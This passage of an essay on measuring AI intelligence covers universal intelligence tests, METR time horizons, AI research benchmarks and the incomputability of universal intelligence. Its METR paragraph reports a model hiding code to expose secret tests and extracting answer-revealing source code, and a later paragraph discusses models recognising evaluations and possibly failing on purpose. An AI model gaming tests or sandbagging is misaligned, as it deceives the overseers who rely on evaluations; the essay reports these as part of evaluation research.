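More draws also don't reduce the uncertainty from environments the tester left out. If the programs over the time limit carry a tenth of the total weight, and an agent's rewards in them could be anything from 0 to 1, the full score is known only to within a range of 0.1, ten times the sampling margin of 0.01. Only a longer time limit can narrow that range. When Legg and Veness raised their limit, they saw no measurable effect on the results. This suggests that leaving out the programs they recovered had made little difference, but it doesn't show whether the programs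 that still ran too long would matter.

### The ranking of agents and its replications

Legg and Veness tested six kinds of agent. The simplest, Random, chooses every action by chance. Freq tracks the average reward from each action and ignores its observations. Three others use Q-learning, which keeps a table of the expected future reward for each action in each situation. Q(0) is the basic version, Q(λ) also credits earlier actions for a reward, and HLQ(λ) adjusts its own learning rate. MC-AIXI is a computable approximation of AIXI that learns a model of its environment and plans by simulating possible futures.

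In trials of 100,000 rounds, scores rose in the order the agents are listed above, from zero for Random to the highest for MC-AIXI. Each agent was tested on 10,000 sampled programs, except MC-AIXI, which was too slow. Giving MC-AIXI more simulations per move steadily raised its score, but giving it a longer memory for its predictions seemed to stop helping beyond a certain point.

The test ranked the agents in the order specialists would have predicted, so it passed a basic check, though Legg and Veness concede that no experiment can confirm that an intelligence test is "correct". The ranking also depended on the length of the trials. MC-AIXI learns slowly and ranked lower in shorter trials, while the order of the other agents stayed the same. To judge whether MC-AIXI was more intelligent than a Q-learner, one would first have to decide how long to let each of them learn.

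In *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System*, Vadinský (2016) repeated the experiment with newly drawn programs. The table gives the new scores minus the original ones, in AIQ points, with margins of error.

| Agent | 1,000 rounds | 10,000 rounds | 100,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freq | −0.1 ± 0.6 | −0.3 ± 0.6 | −1.0 ± 0.7 |
| Q(0) | 0.0 ± 0.6 | −1.2 ± 0.6 | −1.1 ± 0.7 |
| Q(λ) | −0.3 ± 0.6 | −0.9 ± 0.7 | −1.0 ± 0.7 |
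| HLQ(λ) | −0.5 ± 0.6 | −0.9 ± 0.6 | −1.1 ± 0.7 |
| MC-AIXI | 3.5 ± 1.8 | −0.1 ± 1.9 | −4.3 ± 1.8 |

The simple agents' scores changed by little more than a point on a 200-point scale, and the agents' ranking by best score stayed the same. MC-AIXI's scores changed more, perhaps because Legg and Veness had not published the settings they used for it. When Vadinský tried 840 combinations of these settings in the longest trials, the average score ranged from about 27 in the worst group to about 52 in the best. A tester who compares two adjustable agents may therefore be comparing how well somebody tuned them.

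Legg and Veness had reported that the results stayed qualitatively the same when agents had 2, 10 or 20 symbols instead of 5, but in Vadinský's experiments the scores of every agent except Freq fell as the number of possible actions grew, and the agents' ranking changed. The agents' settings may have been too closely fitted to the 5-symbol version. In *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, the full account of the replication, Vadinský (2018) judged the test reliable overall but sensitive to its settings and to the reference machine. The differences between agents were also small, which suggested that the environments might not be complex enough.

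Later results support the same conclusion. *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (Vadinský and Zeman, 2024) used the test to compare two learning methods based on neural networks with ordinary Q-learning. Scores differed widely after short training, but all three methods reached similar maximum scores with enough training. The neural methods can learn in far richer environments than table-based Q-learning can, but a test built from random BF programs apparently captures little of that advantage.

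### The anytime test and Levin's complexity

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) had already argued in *Measuring universal intelligence* that random sampling mostly tests agents on trivial environments. They roughly estimated that the 16 or so environments with a complexity of at most 4 would carry about 95% of the weight. The weighting of Legg and Veness's BF programs was less extreme, with a good share of the weight on programs of 20 symbols or more. But a long program does not necessarily make a hard environment, because an elaborate pattern may appear only after one exact sequence of actions that almost no agent will ever try.

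The proposed anytime test is meant for any agent, whether animal, human or machine, and for any speed of thought. The examiner can stop it at any moment and read a score, which becomes more reliable the longer the test has run. The test differs from plain sampling in how it measures complexity, which environments it admits and how it chooses the next one.

For complexity, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe start from a measure that Leonid Levin introduced in 1973, written Kt. For each program that produces an object, one adds the program's length in bits to the logarithm of the number of steps it takes, and Kt is the smallest such total:

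Kt(x) = min [ l(p) + log time(p) ], over all programs p that produce x

With logarithms to base 2, doubling the running time adds as much to Kt as one extra bit of program. Counting running time in this way makes the measure computable. Take the earlier case in which a 60-bit program has printed the object and a 40-bit program is still running. If the 60-bit program took 2^20 steps, about a million, Kt is at most 80. The 40-bit program can give a lower value only if it finishes in fewer than 2^40 steps, so the searcher can stop running it at that point. Programs longer than 80 bits cannot give a lower value either, so the search is finite.

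The computation may still be very long, since 2^40 is about a trillion steps for that one program. For environments, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe use the slowest response within a fixed number of rounds instead of the total running time. Their measure therefore leaves out some environments that are simple under K because they have short descriptions, but that take a long time to compute.

Hernández-Orallo had already used Kt in the C-test, in which people continue series of letters. The series a, d, g, j has a Kt of 9 and continues with m. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a Kt of 12 and continues with g, because it alternates between a sequence that moves forwards through the alphabet and one that moves backwards. People's results correlated strongly with their scores on an ordinary IQ test. But in 2003 Dowe and P. Sanghi showed that fairly simple programs could do reasonably well on IQ tests,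 so Hernández-Orallo and Dowe turned to tests in which the agent has to act.

They admit only environments in which the agent never loses the ability to affect its rewards, which excludes those that give the same rewards whatever it does. They also require environments to be balanced, meaning that rewards range from −1 to 1 and random behaviour earns zero on average. In one of their examples, a robot faces three cells, each with a button. Pressing the button gives a reward of 1 in the cell with a white ball, −1 in the cell with a black ball, and 0 in the empty cell.

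The white ball is in the first cell half the time, and the black ball is never there. A robot that always presses the first button therefore averages 0.5, while one that always presses the second or the third averages −0.25. A robot that presses at random averages zero, and one that follows the white ball would get a perfect 1. A score of zero therefore matches random play in every environment, and a fast agent can't raise its score just by making more random moves.

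The test begins with the simplest environments and a time allowance of one microsecond. The allowance grows by half after each environment, so it passes one second after 35 of them. The complexity level changes in proportion to half the average reward, so an average of 0.5 raises it by 25% and an average of −0.5 lowers it by 25%. No environment appears twice, which prevents an agent from memorising the answers. If an agent fails on purpose to return to easy environments, the negative rewards count against it.

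The final score is the average reward over all environments, with no extra credit for difficulty. This makes the score hard to interpret, because a strong agent soon faces much harder environments than a weak one. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also had yet to confirm that a competent agent's score would settle above zero if the test ran forever. Their design drops the fixed weights of the original definition, so there is no simple guarantee of how close the result is to universal intelligence.

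Schaul and colleagues proposed a related compromise that uses only games. They too add the logarithm of the running time to the length of an environment's description. The agent has a fixed amount of time and decides when to switch from a learning phase, which is not scored, to an evaluation phase, which is. A slow learner can therefore explore without penalty. They acknowledge that using only games makes the test less general, but the tasks are ones that people already find meaningful.

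### People against a simple learning program

A universal test should place people and machines on one scale. Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) checked this in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, using a simplified version of the anytime test that did not adapt to the player. They compared 20 doctoral students, researchers and teachers from a university department with Q-learning.

Each player moved around a small network of cells. Two other figures, which the experimenters called Good and Evil, moved through the same cells in repeating patterns, one leaving positive rewards and the other negative ones. The players did not know which was which, and the human players saw neutral symbols and coloured squares that gave no clue. Everyone played seven environments of three to nine cells, making 350 moves in all, which took a person about 20 minutes.

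The people averaged 0.237 and Q-learning 0.259, and the difference was not statistically significant. With only 20 people, this does not establish that the two were equal. The 95% interval for the difference, calculated from the published test statistic, runs from a lead of about 0.05 for the people to a lead of about 0.09 for Q-learning. Since scores range from −1 to 1, this rules out any large human advantage in these environments.

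Insa-Cabrera and colleagues found this troubling because they did not consider Q-learning very intelligent. In 2011, university researchers clearly had more general intelligence than a program that fills in a table, so a test that gave them similar scores was missing most of the difference. The test still measured something, since both people and Q-learning earned less as the patterns of Good and Evil became more complex. The correlation was −0.26 for the people and −0.44 for Q-learning.

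Some features of the experiment favoured the program. The experimenters had tuned Q-learning by trying 400 combinations of settings. Legg and Veness suspected that the randomly generated patterns suited algorithms better than people. Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues later added in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone* that the environments were small enough for a table to cover and contained no noise. Good and Evil never reacted to the player, and nothing learned in one exercise helped in the next, although people are good at building on earlier learning.

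The 2011 paper attributes the problem mainly to the weighting. Under a universal distribution, simple patterns are so common that rich interaction hardly ever occurs, even in environments with high Kolmogorov complexity. The paper proposes giving more weight to environments that reward accumulated knowledge and social skill. This objection differs from the sceptic's and is more awkward for the original definition, because an exact calculation of universal intelligence would use the same preference for simplicity and might not have put the people much further ahead.

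### Chollet's definition and the ARC tests

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that performance alone reveals little about a system, because developers can achieve almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far the new tasks differ from that experience.

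The formal version also uses program lengths. A task is hard to generalise to if the shortest program that handles the training examples helps little in writing one that handles the whole task. Prior knowledge is measured by how much the system's initial state shortens the solution. The score rises with the difficulty of generalising and falls with prior knowledge and experience. These quantities are related to K and are also incomputable. Under this definition, a self-improving AI's successor need not be more intelligent if it does better only because it trained on ten times as much data.

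Chollet published the definition with a collection of handmade puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), and did not try to approximate the formula. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry, and the small number of examples limits the solver's experience with each rule.

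The sampling argument does not apply to a handmade collection, because nobody drew its puzzles at random from a defined class of programs. There is therefore no way to calculate a margin of error when using a score on them to estimate performance on a wider range of problems. It is also unclear from the score how much related material was in a model's training data. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model, which had trained on public ARC puzzles, scored 75.7% on a hidden set, and 87.5% with far more computation. ARC's organisers have since produced harder versions. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games whose rules and goals the player must discover, so it is closer to Legg and Hutter's picture of an agent in an unknown environment.

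### SuperARC and the estimation of complexity

*SuperARC*, a 2026 paper in Nature Communications by Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, returns to algorithmic complexity instead of relying on human puzzle-makers as ARC does. In its test, a model receives a sequence of digits and must predict what comes next, or write a formula or program that produces the sequence. A model that has found the pattern should be able to write something much shorter than the sequence.

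To grade the sequences, the testers run a very large number of small programs and count how often each short string comes out. A string that many small programs print receives a low estimate of complexity. For longer sequences, the testers combine the estimates for short pieces. Legg and Veness instead used random programs to avoid calculating complexity. The estimates can reflect regularities that ordinary file compression misses, but they depend on which small programs the testers were able to run.

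Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues regard incomputability as an advantage. A fixed test becomes less useful once developers train for it, whereas sequences can always become more complex, and no program can master them all. They call this an open test for an equally open attribute. The argument has some force against fixed collections of puzzles. But the grades come from a computable estimate of complexity rather than the open-ended true complexity, and a developer could in principle train against that estimate.

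In one experiment, three specialist forecasting models had to predict the last digit of sequences of 0s and 1s. On sequences with a recursive pattern, the best model was right 70% of the time and the other two barely 50%, which is no better than guessing. In another experiment, language models wrote formulas and programs for sequences. As the sequences became more complex, the answers grew longer and less compressible, and eventually they often just repeated the sequence. The language models included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, so these results are a poor guide to current systems.

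The paper also reports that a hybrid method, built on the same theory of complexity, outperformed the specialised forecasting models. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the estimates behind that method also determined which sequences counted as simple and served as the gold standard for the predictions. Like the C-test, SuperARC leaves out interaction. The model never has to explore, plan for a later reward or recover from a bad move, all of which Legg and Hutter's definition covers.

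## The case for testing AI systems on research tasks

Approximate universal tests give an inexact version of the single score for general intelligence that Legg and Hutter aimed for. Many professional AI evaluators have abandoned that aim. They want to know whether a system can do the work that produces better AI, such as training models or deciding which experiment to run next, so they give it samples of that work.

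Recursive self-improvement happens through AI research, so a system's ability to drive it is limited by its skill at that research. An evaluator therefore does not need to answer Yampolskiy's question of how to compare a better chess player with a better poker player, because playing either game well does not help build the next version. Incomputability is not an obstacle either, because the evaluator sets a finite task, such as making a small model train faster, and measures the result.

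A sceptic can answer that AI research is broad, and that the parts that are easy to test may not determine how fast AI improves. Most of the dispute over these tests is about whether those parts do.

### How the time horizon works

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measure of this kind, called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, with length measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant for real-world work.

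METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task as quickly as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, or an expert's estimate where METR has no reliable timings. The professionals have about five years' experience on average but have never seen the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new contractor two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

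METR then connects the model to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and lets it work through many steps. The resulting AI agent attempts each task six times, and an automatic check decides whether it succeeded. Finally METR fits a curve to the results. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the curve predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time, so going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten to twenty. One way to write it is

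P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, b is the steepness of the curve and h is the 50% horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. For an 80% chance, the exponent has to be −ln 4, or about −1.39. If b is 0.6, the task length has to be halved about 2.3 times from h to reach that value, so the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of ten hours would then have an 80% horizon of about two hours and a predicted 35% chance of success on a twenty-hour task.

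The horizon describes how hard a task is, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that succeeding half the time is a low bar and that the tasks cover only software. The first objection matters less where answers are easy to check, since the agent can try again, but retries do not help with every task. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it solved about a third every time, failed about a third every time and had mixed results on the rest. Even with more attempts, it would probably still have failed close to a third of them.

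### When the tasks run out

In January 2026 METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1, a suite with more long tasks. METR (2026) estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023 on the new suite, compared with 165 days on the old one. The newest models soon reached the limit of what the new suite could measure too. The table's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 are METR's, as reproduced in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and those for Claude Opus 4.6 come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. METR measured the other two models in March and June 2026.

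| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper end divided by lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.4 hours | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | 13 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 8 |

When METR published the Mythos Preview estimate in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Estimating the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50% requires many tasks that the model fails. Mythos Preview failed few, so the estimate depended heavily on the few longest tasks, and one more success or failure among them could change it substantially.

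The interval for Mythos Preview spans 2.7 doublings. At one doubling every 131 days, that is almost a year of progress, so two models released nearly a year apart could both fall inside it. Testing an old and a new version on the same tasks removes some of this uncertainty, as it did for Legg and Veness's sampled environments. But only tasks that one version solves and the other fails can distinguish the two, and a saturated suite has few of those.

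Cheating made it hard to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR (2026) detected more cheating by it than by any public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. On one task the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests, and on another it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. METR usually counts such attempts as failures, which gives the 11.3 hours in the table. Counting them as successes would raise the estimate above 270 hours, while discarding them would give 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. Such cheating is one form of Genewein and colleagues' Evaluation Problem.

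Longer tasks would raise the ceiling on what the tests can measure, but timing two specialists on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled labour. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR employee points out that agents had already written an imperfect web browser and C compiler, which would have taken a person weeks or months. The employee also suspects that METR's evaluators might struggle to create new tasks of this kind that are hard enough.

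METR's next update appeared on 20 November 2026. In the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

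METR's human data has also drawn criticism. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls METR's group of human testers exceedingly small and biased. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how much errors in the human times could affect the results. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and taking failed human attempts into account would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Giving harder tasks to stronger people could still distort the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check whether METR had done this.

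Even if time horizons double at a reliable rate, successive doublings may not be equal improvements. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A successor with twice its predecessor's horizon has improved on METR's tasks, but the size of the improvement depends on the predecessor's horizon.

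### Benchmarks of AI research work

Many of METR's tasks are ordinary software work, which is only part of AI research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) surveys benchmarks that are closer to research. In CORE-Bench, an agent reproduces published computational studies from their code and data. MLE-Bench consists of 75 contests from Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. RE-Bench consists of seven research-engineering problems that human experts also attempted under time limits. In PostTrainBench, the agent has a fixed time to further train a small language model to answer questions better, which is a small-scale version of producing a successor.

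Agents have saturated CORE-Bench and outperformed the people they were compared with on several other problems with a fixed goal. In one Anthropic experiment, agents working in parallel looked for better ways to train a strong model using a weaker model's judgements. They made more progress than human researchers in a limited comparison. The company Prime Intellect reported that agents beat its human baseline at speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model.

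METR got a more modest result from the NanoGPT contest, in which volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes through 82 improvements. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR wanted to know how much an agent could spend before a person would be better value. It estimated that people needed about 16 hours, or $2,500, to make training another 1% faster. Six models, each with a budget of up to $10,000, then started from record 78, by which point people had found most of the easy gains.

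Claude Opus 4.8 made a real gain of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. The budget at which an agent and a person were equally cost-effective ranged from $0 to $3,300. The contest's maintainer thought the project could in principle use about 70% of the agents' ideas, though many were not very original. This kind of test has no fixed top score, so it is harder to saturate than a list of tasks, although each further gain is harder to find.

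Existing tests of longer research work contain few tasks. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports from Anthropic's own documentation that Mythos Preview completed two of three AI research tasks that would each take an expert more than 40 hours. If the tasks were a random sample of such work, two successes in three would be compatible with a true success rate from 9% to 99%.

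High scores may also come partly from training aimed at the test or at very similar tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the designers of HCAST, which supplies most of METR's tasks between one minute and 16 hours, published a description of every task. At the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, some ranges of length contained only a few tasks, many of them cybersecurity contests, so a developer could have raised a model's horizon by training it on such contests. This can also happen unintentionally, because laboratories train models by reinforcement learning wherever a program can check the answer, and benchmark designers choose tasks with the same property. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where such training is easiest, and warned that progress on other work might not have sped up as much.

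OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated the share of the company's own research tasks that agents completed on their own. From March to October, that share rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. Success varied widely with the kind of work, from 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs to 35% in launching them and 25% in writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

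On METR's suite, Opus 4.6 already had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in February, while OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes such figures as proof that the benchmark badly misleads people about real work. The gap is real, but the two measurements differ in more than realism. OpenAI estimates how long tasks would take its own staff, who know the code, whereas METR times newcomers. OpenAI's success rate for two-to-four-hour tasks also doubled in seven months. METR's benchmark seems to overstate how much research work agents can take over, but the rapid growth it shows seems to be real.

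Part of the gap comes from what an automatic check leaves out. In a study reported in a research update in METR's *Notes*, maintainers of software projects reviewed code changes by AI agents that had passed a benchmark's tests, and would have rejected roughly half of them.

### Shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues wanted to test research that no program can grade. Some developers had already sent AI-written papers to conferences for blind review. In 2025, Sakana submitted three papers by its AI Scientist-v2 system to a workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. But reviewers disagree a lot. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, reviewed the same papers twice, about half of those accepted the first time would have been rejected the second. A developer can also submit many cheaply produced papers and report only the acceptances.

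In a shadow evaluation, the agent gets the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors review its answer as if for a conference. The agent cannot look up the findings and did not learn them in training, and the reviewers have spent months on the question. Kirgis and colleagues tried this in 2026 with two papers submitted to NeurIPS. One, partly from the UK's AI Security Institute, was about whether researchers can break down a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The other was about how to detect when changes in the data have reduced the accuracy of TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data.

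The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 at a very high reasoning setting, running in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. For each paper it had six days, $3,000 for model usage, separate GPU credits, a virtual computer and full web access. It could check its remaining time and money and hand work to copies of itself, including one that reviewed the finished paper and saw nothing else. Kirgis and colleagues stepped in to fix a software fault, extend the original five-day deadline by a day and ask for more readable writing.

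The authors rejected both papers.

| | Personality traits | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

David Africa, who reviewed the first paper, called its experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". In the second paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside TabPFN without success and concluded that no internal signal could work. Its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called that inference "a huge leap".

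The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments without help, although nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. The reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, and each paper contained a minor finding of some interest. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had faked results to make a paper look better.

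The agents went wrong in deciding what to do with their results. In the personality study, the agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the TabPFN study, it rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never found another, although 110 hours remained before the first deadline. The copies of the agent that reviewed the work and the outside AI reviewing tools found many of the same faults as the human experts, and the copies never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Both runs ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

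Such failures could be due to poor elicitation, meaning that the testers failed to bring out what the model could do. The scaffold crashed repeatedly, and the agent lost some of its accumulated context each time. To check, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN study with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent found a real dataset in which the data had shifted, whereas the first had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying hypotheses, which left little for a proper experiment, and it made no new contribution either. The first runs ended with money and time unspent, so a larger budget alone probably would not have made them succeed.

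Still, the study was very small, with two questions and five runs including the pilots. The reviewers had their own answers to the same questions and knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and they acknowledge that this may have affected the study's design. Six days is also much less time than the original authors spent. The study did not test Claude Fable 5, a stronger model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its ability to do frontier AI research. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the method on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5. Until then, the two rejections are evidence about models from mid-2026.

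Later evidence in METR's November update points to the same conclusion. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results may be due more to the lack of an automatic check than to a general lack of originality. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that AI has helped settle a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years, and in mathematics a failed proof usually exposes a wrong idea.

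### Company thresholds for automated research

An agent that makes a model train faster without cheating has done AI research, whatever it scores on other tests. A pass therefore shows that the system can do that kind of task on that budget, provided it did not cheat or learn the answer in training. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model might have succeeded with a different scaffold or different instructions. It becomes evidence that the model lacks the ability only after testers have tried seriously to improve its performance, as Kirgis and colleagues began to do with their second scaffold.

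AI companies rely heavily on their models' failures in tests. Their safety frameworks set levels of ability at which they will add protections, and to keep using a model under its existing protections, a company has to argue that the model is still below the next level. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, one such level for AI self-improvement is called Critical. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of it and could not fully automate AI research. METR had no usable figure for the model's time horizon, so it based this judgment on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. OpenAI's lawyers had the right to review what METR published, though METR writes that it changed none of its conclusions because of the review.

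As Rodriguez describes it, Anthropic reaches its threshold when AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. No single research task can show that a company has reached this point, so it has to infer AI's effect on its research from tests, what its staff report or the pace of its progress.

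In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued, partly from a survey of how its employees used Opus 4.6, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from that model, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. In a review published in May, METR found the evidence inadequate. The survey had too few respondents and its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Earlier METR research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. METR also objected that Anthropic had addressed full automation but overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research well before that.

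METR would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence from after Opus 4.6 came out, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. This is a reasonable way to judge a model that has been in wide use for months, but developers can't use it to decide whether to release a new one. METR therefore urged Anthropic to report measures that would give earlier warning, and also to improve the survey.

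A failure would mean even less if a model could recognise the test and had a reason to fail it. In November, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor examined 19 alignment evaluations, which test how a model chooses to behave, and 36 capability evaluations. According to METR's summary, recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because something in the setting looks fake. This finding does not show that any model has failed a research test on purpose. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents that they were being evaluated, because they considered it increasingly impractical to hide this from capable models and wanted to explain exactly what standard the papers had to meet.

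Anthropic said in August 2026 that it did not believe its models had reached its threshold. In November, after METR had spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that the company appeared to have crossed it already. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes the remark.

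## What incomputability forbids and what it leaves possible

An evaluator who tests research work does not need universal intelligence, Υ, but the sceptic's argument about it still needs an answer. The sceptic infers that nobody can measure Υ from the fact that no program can calculate it. That inference is doubtful, because a program may get closer and closer to an incomputable number without being able to tell how close it is.

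### Degrees of incomputability

A number is computable if a program can calculate it to any requested accuracy and then stop. The square root of 2 is computable because a program can calculate it to a thousand decimal places, a million, or any other number requested.

A number is approximable from below if a program can list better and better lower bounds that converge to it, even if there is no way to compute how far off each bound is. An example is the probability that the reference machine prints 1 as its first symbol when its program is chosen by coin flips. To approximate it, we run more and more programs for longer and longer, and add 2^(−l) to a running total whenever a new program of l bits prints 1 as its first symbol. The total never falls, and it converges to the probability. But we can't tell how far off it is at any point, because some programs are always still running and any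 of them may yet print a 1.

A question is limit-computable if a program's guesses eventually settle on the right answer, even if nobody can tell when they have settled. Whether a given program halts is such a question. A second program can guess "runs forever", run the first, and change its guess to "halts" if the first one stops. The guess changes at most once and ends up right, but while the first program is running, nobody can tell whether the guess will change.

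A number can be limit-computable too, if the guesses converge on it, possibly from both sides. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) lists Solomonoff's prediction of the next symbol as an example. The prediction is a ratio of two numbers that can each be approximated from below, so each newly found program may push the estimate up or down. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), limit-computable is the highest degree that an ordinary computer can approach, and anything harder needs a device that can tell whether a program halts.

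### Approaching an agent's score from below

Legg and Veness call Υ "only asymptotically computable". More exactly, a program can approximate an agent's score from below if the agent is itself a program, rewards are never negative, and a program can list the environments.

The procedure runs every environment on the list for longer and longer. For each environment, it keeps the shortest program found so far and replaces it only when it finds a shorter one, so the environment's weight can only rise. It also simulates the agent in that environment for more and more rounds, and later rewards can only add to the total. Since neither the weights nor the reward totals ever fall, the sum is always a lower bound on Υ and converges to Υ as the search continues.

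In the earlier example, agent B earned 0.9 in an environment with complexity 5. If the search has so far found only a 7-bit program for that environment, B's reward there has a weight of 1/128 and adds 0.007 to B's score. When the search finds the 5-bit program, the contribution rises to 0.028.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proves that an agent's expected reward in an environment can be approximated from below when rewards are zero or positive. With negative rewards, the approximating sum could fall as well as rise. One could then approximate gains and losses separately and subtract, but the difference would be only limit-computable.

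Legg and Hutter's original definition does not meet the condition about the list. It admits only environments that always produce another perception, and no program can list exactly those, since it would have to determine whether each candidate will get stuck in some later round. Leike and Hutter use a wider class, which includes environments that may stop and then give no further reward. A program can list that class, so the result holds for this slightly altered Υ. The original score may be harder to approach.

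### Why the error stays unknown

A lower bound of 0.2 is of little use to a tester who cannot say whether the true score is 0.21 or 0.9. The tester can put an upper limit on the error, because the total weight is 1 and the unexamined environments can account for no more than 1 minus the weight of those examined. But this limit never shrinks to zero, because part of the total weight belongs to programs that run forever without producing an environment, and the tester cannot tell all of these from programs that are merely slow.

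A tester who knew the total weight of all environments could solve the problem by searching until the weight found was within 0.01 of the total and then ignoring the rest, but the total is also incomputable.

To see why, suppose somebody knew the total weight and searched for descriptions of environments until the weight found was less than 1/1024 short of it. By then the search would have found the shortest description of every environment that has one under 10 bits. A shorter description at least doubles an environment's weight, so finding a new one of 9 bits or fewer would add at least 1/1024 and push the sum past the total. The searcher would therefore know every complexity below 10. The same argument works for any number of bits if the search gets close enough to the total, so a program that could compute the total weight could also compute Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can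 do.

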